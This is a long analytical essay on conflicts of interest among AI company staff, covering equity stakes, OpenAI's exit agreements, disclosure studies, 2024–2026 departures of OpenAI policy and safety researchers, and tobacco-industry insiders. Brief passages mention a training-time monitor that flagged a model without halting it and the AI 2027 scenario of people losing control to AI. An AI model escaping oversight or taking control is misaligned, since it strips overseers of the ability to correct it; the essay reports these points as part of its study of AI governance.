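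Some people notice how far they had adapted only after they leave. When Thomson returned to Cambridge, Massachusetts, to teach, perhaps his biggest shock was realising that his students could become numbers on the planners' charts. He had known in Washington that young men were fighting the war, but in Cambridge he saw them every day. Former AI company staff may have similar experiences, though they also make new friends whose strong opinions may bias them. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that pessimists about AI need a plan for that bias too.

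## Equity stakes as a conflict of interest

Frontier AI developers pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, so a policy employee who argues for a strict law may lose money if it passes. The Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith thought that shares bias people much less than status and friendship do. That may be right, but outsiders can measure equity, and governments already have rules for it in other fields.

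### How staff get equity and when they can sell it

New employees usually receive options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which turn into shares later. For years OpenAI instead granted "profit participation units", which entitled the holder to part of any future profits. Many of its employees earned more from these units than from their salaries. Equity normally vests, meaning it becomes the employee's in stages, often over four years. Someone who receives $800,000 of equity on those terms and leaves after two years keeps $400,000 and loses the rest.

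Shares in a private company are hard to sell. The company usually has to arrange a sale, called a tender offer, and decides when it happens and who may take part. OpenAI held tender offers worth $1.5 billion in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025, and by August 2026 it had bought back about $7 billion more from current and former staff, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (金融界, 2026). In June, *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the total that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at $14 billion.

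A public offering gradually ends the company's control over who can sell. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Lock-up agreements prevent insiders from selling everything at once. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) found that current and former staff and directors, excluding the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, with more becoming available every few weeks. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). OpenAI staff will depend on company-run sales for longer. Their finance chief has told them that the company will go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

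Vested shares give people a reason to care about the company's value, even after they leave. Unvested shares also give them a reason to avoid being fired.

### What a law might cost one employee

A hypothetical policy employee earns $300,000 a year and holds $2 million in equity. A law that cut the company's value by 5% would cost her $100,000, or four months' pay before tax.

Rising valuations have made such sums much larger. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that Anthropic had previously been valued at $183 billion and was in talks to raise money at $350 billion. By June, its latest private round had valued it at $965 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO amid rapid growth* (2026). If the employee's equity was worth $2 million at the $183 billion valuation, it would have been worth about $16 million at the public offering, ignoring the new shares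 Anthropic issued in between. The same 5% would then cost her about $820,000, or more than two and a half years' pay. OpenAI's value rose more slowly, from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculated that Anthropic's outstanding options and stock units averaged $43.9 million per employee at the offering price. That figure does not subtract what staff must pay to use their options, and it may differ greatly from what a lobbyist hired last year holds. Options also magnify losses. An option to buy a $20 share for $10 is worth about $10, so if the share falls 5% to $19, the option loses about 10%.

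The $100,000 overstates how much the employee would lose by speaking up, because one person rarely decides whether a law passes. If her arguments made the law 1 percentage point more likely to pass, she would lose $1,000 on average. But if half of her $2 million had not vested, and opposing the executives made her 5 points more likely to lose her job, she would lose $50,000 on average. On these invented figures, an employee who cared only about her own money would have fifty times more reason to fear losing her job than to fear the law.

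A safety law also doesn't necessarily lower the company's value. If it prevented a disaster at a careless rival, it might spare the whole industry a much harsher law. An employee who owns shares would then have a financial reason to support it, although executives may see the cost of compliance more clearly than the benefit of avoiding a disaster.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo lost confidence in OpenAI, left his policy research job there in April 2024, and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He expected the refusal to cost him all his vested equity, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

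On 17 May Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that the agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all their vested equity, which employees generally regard as pay they have already earned. Vox called this threat fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley (AllSides, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*, 2024).

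OpenAI's staff had accepted part of this arrangement when they joined, mostly without noticing. Their joining papers required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units. Lawyers commonly use that phrase for a simple waiver of legal claims, but the release OpenAI gave departing staff also contained the ban on criticism and a duty to keep the ban secret. The company could also exclude former staff from tender offers, so someone might keep their units but never be able to sell them.

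Sam Altman apologised the day after the Vox report. He said OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and never would, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He also said that the provision should never have been in the company's documents and that he had not known about it. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

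Vox then published company documents that Altman and Kwon had signed. Gizmodo took them as a sign that Altman did know. A signature doesn't prove that a chief executive read every clause, but Kwon's position was harder to defend because he had signed a separation letter that, in the text Hasnain reproduces, stated the 60-day condition plainly.

Within a week of the first report, OpenAI said it was contacting former employees who had signed the standard agreement. It promised not to cancel their vested equity, and it released them from the ban on criticizing the company unless the company had also agreed not to criticize them. They still had to protect confidential information. Kokotajlo should therefore not have lost his equity in the end, though he could not have known that when he refused.

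Altman's statement that OpenAI never took anyone's equity may well be true, but the threat of losing it had still worked. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, wrote that May that he had signed only to keep his vested equity. For about a year, people who read his work could not have known that he had promised not to criticise the company. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders also could not tell whether other former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed away the right to make them.

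### Who has to disclose, sell or step aside

US law treats a financial interest in an AI company very differently depending on who holds it. A federal criminal statute (18 U.S.C. § 208) bars executive branch officials from working on matters that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. They can stay out of the matter, sell the asset or seek a waiver. Small holdings in listed companies are exempt. If the employee in the example joined the Commerce Department with her $2 million in shares, she normally could not help write a rule for frontier developers until she had sold them.

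| Speaker | Must they disclose shares? | Must they sell or step aside? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive-branch official | Yes, in posts that require a financial report | Yes, unless the holding is exempt or they get a waiver |
| Member of Congress | Yes, publicly | Generally no |
| Academic author | Usually, to the journal | Rarely |
| Company employee testifying to Congress | No general duty beyond naming the employer | No |
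| Think-tank researcher | Depends on the think tank | Depends on the think tank |

The statute does not cover the president. Transformer reported that Donald Trump bought between $1 million and $5 million of Nvidia shares a week before the Commerce Department allowed the company to sell chips to China. The Trump Organization said he has no role in making these investments.

Academics face lighter rules. Many journals ask authors to declare competing interests, and US rules for federally funded health research require scientists to tell their university about relevant holdings above $5,000. Editors and universities often rely on researchers to report these interests honestly.

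House committees ask outside witnesses about federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not about shares they own. An expert panel may include a company employee to represent the industry, without expecting that person to be impartial. This is reasonable if everyone treats the employee as a representative, but it works less well when the other members have known the employee for years as a safety researcher.

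A truthful answer about shares in one company can leave out other financial interests. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. According to Transformer, a court filing three years later showed that he held more than $2 billion in companies that had worked with OpenAI, and the House Oversight Committee began investigating his potential conflicts of interest. The filing does not establish what he held in 2023.

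Former employees can keep their equity while advising the government or writing about the law at a think tank. Hilton's case is one of the few on record, but his nonprofit does technical research. Private companies do not publish lists of their shareholders, and think tanks set their own disclosure policies, so a reader often cannot tell whether the author of a report on AI regulation would lose money if governments adopted its advice.

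The allegations that reach the press often involve looser ties. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a White House technology adviser in 2021 and 2022, hired staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, which some people called a conflict of interest. This connection is much weaker than owning shares, because an official can have worked with a nonprofit without gaining anything when its donor's investments rise in value. Section 208 deals with officials' finances and would not normally apply to shared funders or friendships.

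### How a stake changes judgement

Several experiments suggest that people with a stake in an outcome come to believe what suits them. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviewed studies based on a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Participants all read the same case papers, and the experimenters randomly assigned them to act for the motorcyclist or the driver. Before negotiating, each participant guessed the judge's award and could earn a bonus for accuracy. In one study, those acting for the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher on average than those acting for the driver.

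In another version, some pairs learned their roles before reading the case papers and others only afterwards. The first group failed to reach a settlement 28% of the time and the second 6%. The bias seems to enter largely while people are taking in the facts. An AI company's policy staff also know which side they are on before they read a bill. Warning participants about the bias did little to remove it, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case helped.

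In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) similarly found that when experimenters linked participants to either the buyer or the seller of a company, their estimates of its value favoured that side. The bias persisted in private estimates that participants were paid to make accurately, which suggests that they believed their own figures.

Professional training does not seem to prevent this. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a study that gave 139 working auditors ambiguous accounting decisions. Those asked to imagine that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for a firm that did business with it.

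These findings explain how equity could make an employee find the case against the law more convincing even when, as in the example, her own arguments barely affect what her shares are worth. But the participants in the first two studies played for small sums and had no prior attachment to either side. A safety-motivated employee who believes that AI could kill her children also has a strong personal interest in good rules. No study has measured how these two interests combine in AI company staff, or whether a stake of several million dollars biases people more than a few dollars do.

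### Testing the remedies

The most common remedy is disclosure, but it can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. They received suggestions from advisers who could study the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when the estimates were too high.

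Advisers paid for high estimates recommended estimates of about $20 a jar on average when they kept this secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough, so they earned less than people who had been told nothing. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected and partly because they felt that a warning made exaggerating fair.

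Unlike the coin advisers, people outside the laboratory can sometimes get rid of their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, having to disclose it led more of them to avoid it. If a think tank published its authors' shareholdings, some might therefore sell their shares.

Readers would also learn more from a think-tank author's disclosure than from a lobbyist's. A senator's aide already knows that Anthropic pays its lobbyist, so learning that the lobbyist also owns shares mostly adds detail. But learning that an apparently independent author owns shares could change how the aide reads the whole report. A useful disclosure would include roughly how much equity the person holds, how much of it has vested and whether they can sell it.

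Selling the shares reduces the conflict of interest more than disclosing them does. A company could pay its policy staff entirely in cash, or in funds that track the whole stock market. In the example, the law would then no longer cost the employee $100,000, but she would still depend on executives for her salary and promotion. This would also be expensive for the company, and candidates might go to a rival that offers shares.

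Anthropic already wants some of the people who oversee it to have no financial stake in the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the board, as a body of "financially disinterested trustees". Anthropic could argue that lobbyists don't need the same independence, because their job is to represent the company and the trustees' job is to judge it. That distinction is fair but awkward for policy staff who want officials to treat them as impartial experts.

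Recusal is of little use inside a company. A government official with a conflict over one rule can leave it to a colleague, but a policy employee who stayed out of every bill that might affect the share price would have no work left. The employee could still decline to join a government panel as an independent expert, or decline to vote on its recommendations.

Pledging to give shares away can enlarge an employee's conflict of interest if the company matches the pledge. Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation programme in which the company matches pledged shares three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. If the employee in the example pledged half of her $2 million, a 5% fall would lose her only $50,000 personally. But with a three-for-one match, her charities would be due shares worth $4 million and would lose $200,000.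 The total loss she might care about would rise from $100,000 to $250,000.

Pledging to donate equity can leave a conflict of interest, especially for the people the pledge is supposed to free from one. An employee who wanted the money for personal spending would be less conflicted after pledging half of it. But an employee who thinks that every $5,000 donated saves a life might care more about a fall in the share price after pledging than before, and could sincerely believe that a law that lowers the price will lead to more deaths.

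Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80% of their stakes to philanthropy. Pollard reports that the pledges were worth a combined $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. If they gave the full amount at that price, they would still hold about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. A 5% fall in the share price would then cost each founder about $200 million on average.

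The founders would also keep control over many shareholder votes, because they jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A founder keeps a say in how that share is voted as long as they retain at least 2% of the ordinary voting shares they held at the offering. Giving money away therefore reduces a founder's personal gain but not their power, although the trust still chooses most of the board.

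Large donations could also spread the conflict to the organisations that receive them. A safety group expecting a gift of Anthropic shares would have a reason to hope that the price stayed high until the gift arrived. But the prospect of money has not kept all of Anthropic's old allies on its side. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the newly public company and the safety movement that helped to create it.

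### When equity pays for opposition

Selling their equity can also make employees harder to control. The imaginary employee's $2 million, before tax, would cover more than ten years of living expenses at $150,000 a year. She could then object to her employer's lobbying, resign, or work for a campaign group that pays a third of her old salary. An equally worried colleague with a mortgage and no savings would find all of this harder.

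Some AI company staff have spent large sums opposing their employers or supporting stricter rules. One of the OpenAI employees who funded a rival to the company president's super PAC gave $200,000. Few people could afford that from salary alone, though nobody has reported where the money came from. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, publicly resigned from Google DeepMind in July 2026 over its AI contract with the Pentagon. According to Mission Local, he gave at least half of the roughly $19,000 that DeepMind employees donated to Scott Wiener's congressional campaign. He said he gave partly because US law did not require frontier developers to tell the federal government about cybersecurity incidents. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company, so its employees can sell vested shares without waiting for a tender offer.

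These donors were researchers and engineers, and there is no comparable record of a government affairs employee using equity to fight the employer's position. Kokotajlo, who did work on policy, is the clearest case of someone risking such a stake to speak. His example shows that equity does not determine what people do, but it stands out largely because so many others signed.

Wealth may also change who works at these companies. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was worried about attracting people who cared more about money than its mission. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave. If the most worried employees are also the most willing to leave once they can afford to, the policy team could become more comfortable with the company's positions even if no one changes their mind.

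Anthropic's lock-ups provide an unusual way to test how much equity restrains people. Most staff will be able to sell most of their shares from spring 2027, a date unrelated to any particular bill. If policy employees start criticising the company soon afterwards, though its conduct has not changed, some of them had probably kept quiet because of their shares. If they remain as supportive as before, agreement or loyalty would better explain their support, although many will still hold unvested shares that they could lose.

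## Resignations of OpenAI policy and governance researchers

At least six researchers left policy and governance jobs at OpenAI between April and November 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his equity to avoid signing the exit agreement, was among the first. All six studied how companies and governments should handle AI, and there is no sign that any of them lobbied legislators. Their departures are therefore better evidence about policy research than about government affairs work.

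Many technical safety staff left in the same year. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in May. They had led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI far more capable than people. John Schulman, a co-founder, left in August, and Lilian Weng, the vice-president for research and safety, left in November. Kokotajlo estimated that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work) had fallen from about 30 to 16 by August. Most of the leavers named in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) were technical researchers. They also had their own grievance, that OpenAI had not given the Superalignment team all the computing power it had promised.

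### Six departures in 2024

| Researcher | Job at OpenAI | Left in 2024 | Main reason given | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen O'Keefe | Governance researcher | April | No complaint on record | Research director at the Institute for Law & AI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April | Lost confidence in the company | Campaigning and forecasting |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy researcher | May | Concerns about how the company made and enforced decisions | Opposed OpenAI's restructuring in court |
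| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | October | Publishing limits, independence and more influence outside | Founded a nonprofit that promotes AI audits |
| Richard Ngo | Governance researcher | November | Several, including weaker trust | Planned mostly independent research |
| Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher | November | Saw no place for her work inside | Joined Eleos AI, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems |

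After more than four years on OpenAI's governance team, O'Keefe wrote that he was still pursuing "safe and beneficial AGI, but now in an independent role", according to Gizmodo's *Cullen O'Keefe*. His departure should not be counted as a resignation in protest. His silence about OpenAI proves little, since its standard exit agreement still banned criticism that April.

### Loss of trust

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", as Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* reports. His doubts began before the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. When Altman returned, three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, and Kokotajlo told Goldman that this "sort of sealed the deal".

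He also said that people at OpenAI had a plan in 2022 for companies to test for long-term risks and promise to act if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. The results would give legislators a template. He called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan, though he had left four months before the company announced its opposition. The plan still partly succeeded, because SB 53, which OpenAI also lobbied against, builds on the companies' own safety frameworks. Staff who establish a practice inside a company can therefore help shape a law that the company's lobbyists oppose.

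Kokotajlo did not regret joining OpenAI. He thought he had "probably made a positive difference" and wished only that he had left sooner.

Krueger gave notice on 14 May, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. According to Business Insider, she said she had decided independently, and that she shared their concerns and had others. She wanted better decision-making, accountability, transparency and enforcement of policies, and more effort to limit AI's effects on inequality, rights and the environment. Much of what she wanted has little to do with catastrophic risk.

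Krueger also wrote that technology companies can weaken their critics by sowing "division among those raising concerns". Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, took this to suggest that OpenAI was doing so, but Krueger was writing about technology companies in general. Krueger also praised her teammates and listed policy work that others were continuing, including the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

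Ngo announced his departure on 13 November. He wrote that there was "no single main driver of my decision", according to Data Center Dynamics. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reports that one reason was unanswered questions about the previous year, which had weakened his trust that his work at OpenAI would do lasting good. Ngo thought OpenAI was well on track to build AGI, but had gradually realised how much harder it was to help make AGI go well. He also said he had "really enjoyed" his time there.

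### Brundage and the limits on publishing

Brundage, who managed both Krueger and Ngo, announced in October that he was leaving after more than six years. He had been head of policy research before advising OpenAI's executives and board on their readiness for AGI. He gave three reasons for leaving and said he could not easily rank them.

One reason was that staying at OpenAI limited his research. He lacked time for work he thought important, and so many people reviewed the company's publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on every subject he cared about. He considered some limits on publishing reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's.

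Brundage also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people daily, and that the public is right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Third, he had already told the executives and board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He expected to be more effective outside the company at preparing the rest of the world, including by working on regulation of companies like OpenAI.

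Brundage's account of his departure does not amount to a protest. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, but he thought the company's leaders would mostly agree, and he still recommended OpenAI to most people who asked whether to work there. He thought working from outside was more often the better choice for policy research than for safety and security work, though OpenAI needed "some people internally" to push for good policy positions. Hermle's essay reached a similar conclusion about where policy researchers are most useful, but gave insiders a much smaller role.

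One remark by Brundage complicates the claim that safety-motivated staff lend their company cover. He wrote that people often dismiss industry warnings about fast AI progress as hype, and that he looked forward to giving such warnings independently. Working for OpenAI had made him less credible on that subject. But an official could reasonably distrust a company's employee on how powerful its products are and still trust the same employee too much on the wording of an amendment.

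Brundage blamed the publishing limits on OpenAI's high profile. Kokotajlo was harsher, describing a "chilling effect" on research into AGI's risks and saying the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Both explanations may be right, since a company under constant scrutiny has more reason to let its communications staff review research. But if lobbyists can hold back a paper, people whose job is to win political arguments help choose which of the team's work officials can read.

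The limits may also have come from OpenAI's leadership. Fortune (2024) noted that Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

### The end of the AGI Readiness team

OpenAI broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left. The team's economists moved under the new chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage helped transfer some of the projects to Josh Achiam, who was building a group called Mission Alignment. Obsolete's *End of an Era* complained that Brundage had buried the news of the team's breakup in his announcement, and described his exit as a sign that the old OpenAI was dead.

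Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how technology companies dissolve a critical team in a reorganisation and then say that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The AGI Readiness team fits this description only loosely, because its leader had chosen to leave and helped transfer its projects. Mission Alignment, which inherited those projects, fits better. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, 16 months after the transfer.

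Campbell left OpenAI at the end of November. She had worked closely with Brundage and had once led a team called Policy Frontiers, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. In her farewell message, she cited his departure and the end of the team, and said she could pursue OpenAI's mission "more effectively externally".

Her work had covered testing for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and whether AI systems might be sentient. She thanked OpenAI for supporting this "slightly weird kind of policy research" but could no longer see a place for it there. The past year's changes had also unsettled her, and she urged her colleagues to say true things "even if they are inconvenient". Her reasons for leaving were mixed too, the most concrete being the loss of her team.

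### Tom Cunningham and the economic research team

The next dispute about publishing centred on the economists who had belonged to AGI Readiness. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing rigorous research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relies on WIRED's reporting. At least one other member of the team had left.

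WIRED's anonymous sources thought that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on economic harms, such as lost jobs, and that it preferred favourable findings. One recent report, for example, found that OpenAI's tools saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

Jason Kwon replied on Slack that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects, Futurism reports. He argued that OpenAI was not just a research institution, because it was putting the technology into the world and people expected it "to take agency for the outcomes". This is a fair point about what the company should do, but it doesn't answer Cunningham. A company can work on retraining displaced workers and still publish an estimate of their number. Kwon's argument also gives managers a reason to hold back any finding for which they have no remedy yet.

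OpenAI spokesman Rob Friedlander denied that the company suppressed research and said the team's work had expanded since Chatterji arrived. The work could have expanded even if Cunningham was right, because a team can publish more papers while dropping unwelcome ones. Friedlander also said the research helps policymakers understand AI's effects. If OpenAI selects which findings to publish, policymakers who treat them as ordinary economics research will trust them too much, as one would expect if the team lends the company cover.

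Publishing gloomy findings doesn't prove that research is independent either. eWeek contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. A better test of independence is whether a company publishes results that contradict what it has told legislators. For Anthropic, this might be a study finding few job losses.

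### David Robinson and the launch reports

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. His job lay between policy and technical safety. He led the safety team's work on transparency, the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). These documents matter to regulators because SB 53 allows fines for companies that break their published frameworks.

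Robinson wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" (LADbible, 2026, *OpenAI safety expert quits*). He mainly criticized the culture, which he told NPR "is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). In his account, OpenAI released systems, waited for problems and then fixed them, and he thought the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

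新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* gives more of Robinson's argument, in a sensational tone. He said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing a nuclear meltdown or financial collapse. In one incident after the Hugging Face attack, a monitor raised an alarm about a model but did not shut it down, and someone stopped the training by hand two and a half hours later. Staff were so rushed that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes. He concluded that the pressure for safety had to come from outside.

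That conclusion counts against the influence claim, because Robinson had held a job in which an insider might hope to make a company safer. But he wrote the rules and reports without controlling the pace of launches, so his experience is weaker evidence about staff who can delay a launch. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that in the weeks before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled its latest model over problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced models. His resignation cannot have caused this. The pause shows that OpenAI could slow down when the danger was plain enough, but Robinson wanted layers of protection that work before anyone notices a danger.

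Some readers were cynical about his motives. 爱范儿 quotes a proposal that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. This information would be useful but hard to interpret, because someone who still owns shares may lose money by damaging the company's reputation, while someone who has sold them all can criticise it without that risk. Readers would also need other evidence to judge whether the monitor had failed to stop the model.

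### What OpenAI changed

The clearest change came after Kokotajlo refused to sign his exit agreement. OpenAI backed down on the agreements within a week of Vox's first report, which relied on documents that outsiders could check and alarmed current employees, whose shares were at risk. A general complaint about trust would have given the company less reason to act quickly.

There is no comparable sign that the departures loosened the limits on publishing. Kokotajlo complained about those limits in August 2024, Brundage in October and Cunningham a year later. OpenAI kept writing safety rules, however. It released a second version of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, on the day that Obsolete asked about another senior departure for *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

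Former staff had a better chance to affect OpenAI's restructuring. In April 2025 twelve of them, including Kokotajlo, Krueger, Ngo and Campbell, asked a federal court to consider a brief opposing a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control, crediting talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the legal power to obstruct the plan. Many others had also objected, but the former employees could describe how OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit and reassure its staff. They could hardly have filed the brief while still working there.

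### Attention and influence after leaving

Legislators took more notice of what former staff did after resigning than of the resignations. In the "right to warn" letter, which the committee analysis of SB 1047 quoted, former staff asked for something a bill could provide, whereas a farewell message that mentions trust or culture gives legislators much less they can act on.

None of the six gave OpenAI's position on a particular bill as a reason for leaving, which limits what the departures can tell us about lobbying. A former employee told Lapowsky that Chris Lehane's growing power over policy contributed to some exits, but did not publicly link it to anyone in the table. By contrast, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, tied her resignation in February 2026 to one decision that readers could judge for themselves, the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026, *AI employee exits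 safety ethics*).

After so many departures, each new one may also have seemed less striking. By the summer of 2026, Gizmodo was comparing OpenAI's safety leaders to the drummers that the spoof rock band Spinal Tap keeps losing.

Kokotajlo has probably become better known than he would have been inside OpenAI. In April 2025 he and several co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI speeds up AI research and people may lose control. Vice-President JD Vance said the following month that he had read it, which shows its reach but not that it changed any policy. OpenAI's communications staff would surely have wanted a say in such a document, so Kokotajlo's freedom to publish it is one of the better arguments for leaving.

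Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies. Illinois made audits mandatory in 2026, but others had campaigned for them too, and no public record shows how much difference he made. He had accepted that he would know less about the newest systems after leaving OpenAI, but thought public information was enough to justify urgency. That argument is more convincing for general advice about audits than for judging whether an unreleased model is safe.

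These later careers also complicate the comparison between a company job and an outside one. People listened to Kokotajlo after he left partly because he had spent years at OpenAI. For some researchers, it may be best to spend a few years inside, learn how the company works, and leave while they can still speak freely. This works only if they do leave, and if they sign nothing on leaving that prevents them from using what they learned.

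### Whether the departures removed a restraint

After the six left, OpenAI should have become less careful in their areas of work if they had been restraining it, or behaved much the same if they had little influence.

The evidence suggests that these researchers did little to restrain OpenAI's positions on legislation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, while Brundage, Ngo and Campbell still worked there. After they left, it supported the Illinois liability shield in April 2026, a move someone like Brundage might have tried to stop, but then disowned the shield and endorsed compulsory audits. Other employees, Lehane's leadership and outside events seem to have had more influence.

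Policy researchers could not decide which bills OpenAI would oppose, but they seem to have left behind internal practices that others could maintain. Brundage credits his teams with starting the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, and with driving its first several system cards, the public reports on a new model's risks. This is his own account of his work, but it is specific. OpenAI continued to publish system cards after he left, and Robinson oversaw many of them.

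Researchers who resigned from OpenAI may already have lost influence over what it published. People often leave for that reason, so a drop in paper approvals that becomes visible after a departure may have caused the departure. OpenAI's records of which papers it approved could help show which came first. In an invented example, reviewers approved 16 of 20 papers with unwelcome findings in the year before a research head left and 9 of 20 in the year after. The departure may then have removed a restraint on blocking such papers. If approvals had already fallen to 9 in the final year, the head probably left after losing the argument over publication. The records would also need to include papers that researchers abandoned because they expected a refusal.

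Drafts of the company's policy positions would be just as useful, especially if certain objections stopped appearing in them after a particular person left. The most informative departures would be those unrelated to the company, such as a researcher moving abroad for a spouse's job. Losing influence would not have caused such a move, so if OpenAI started rejecting more papers or taking harder positions soon afterwards, the researcher had probably been restraining it.

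## Reformers inside tobacco, oil and social media companies

The internal records that would show whether safety staff restrained OpenAI are still private. Lawsuits and leaks have made many such records public in the tobacco, oil and social media industries, so outsiders can trace what employees knew, whom they told and how their employers responded. Because most of these employees were scientists or engineers, their cases are better evidence of what worried insiders in general can achieve than of what worried lobbyists can achieve.

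### Nicotine research at Philip Morris

In 1980 the cigarette maker Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, a psychologist who studied how drugs affect the brain and behaviour, to help find a substitute for nicotine that would reward the brain in the same way without straining the heart. In his *Written Direct Testimony* for the US government's later case against the industry, DeNoble recalled thinking that a tobacco company was asking him to make its product safer. Some of his colleagues were less sure. William Farone, another scientist hired to develop safer products, remembered a debate in 1982 about "are you being used or are you doing something good", according to Salon's *Civil warrior* (2000).

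DeNoble's team fitted rats with tubes so that pressing a lever sent nicotine into a vein, and the rats kept pressing. They stopped when the team gave them a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, but not when they got one that blocks its effects only outside the brain and spinal cord. DeNoble told his managers that this did not by itself prove nicotine addictive, and rats worked less hard for it than for cocaine. But a US government agency used the same basic test to judge whether people were likely to abuse a drug.

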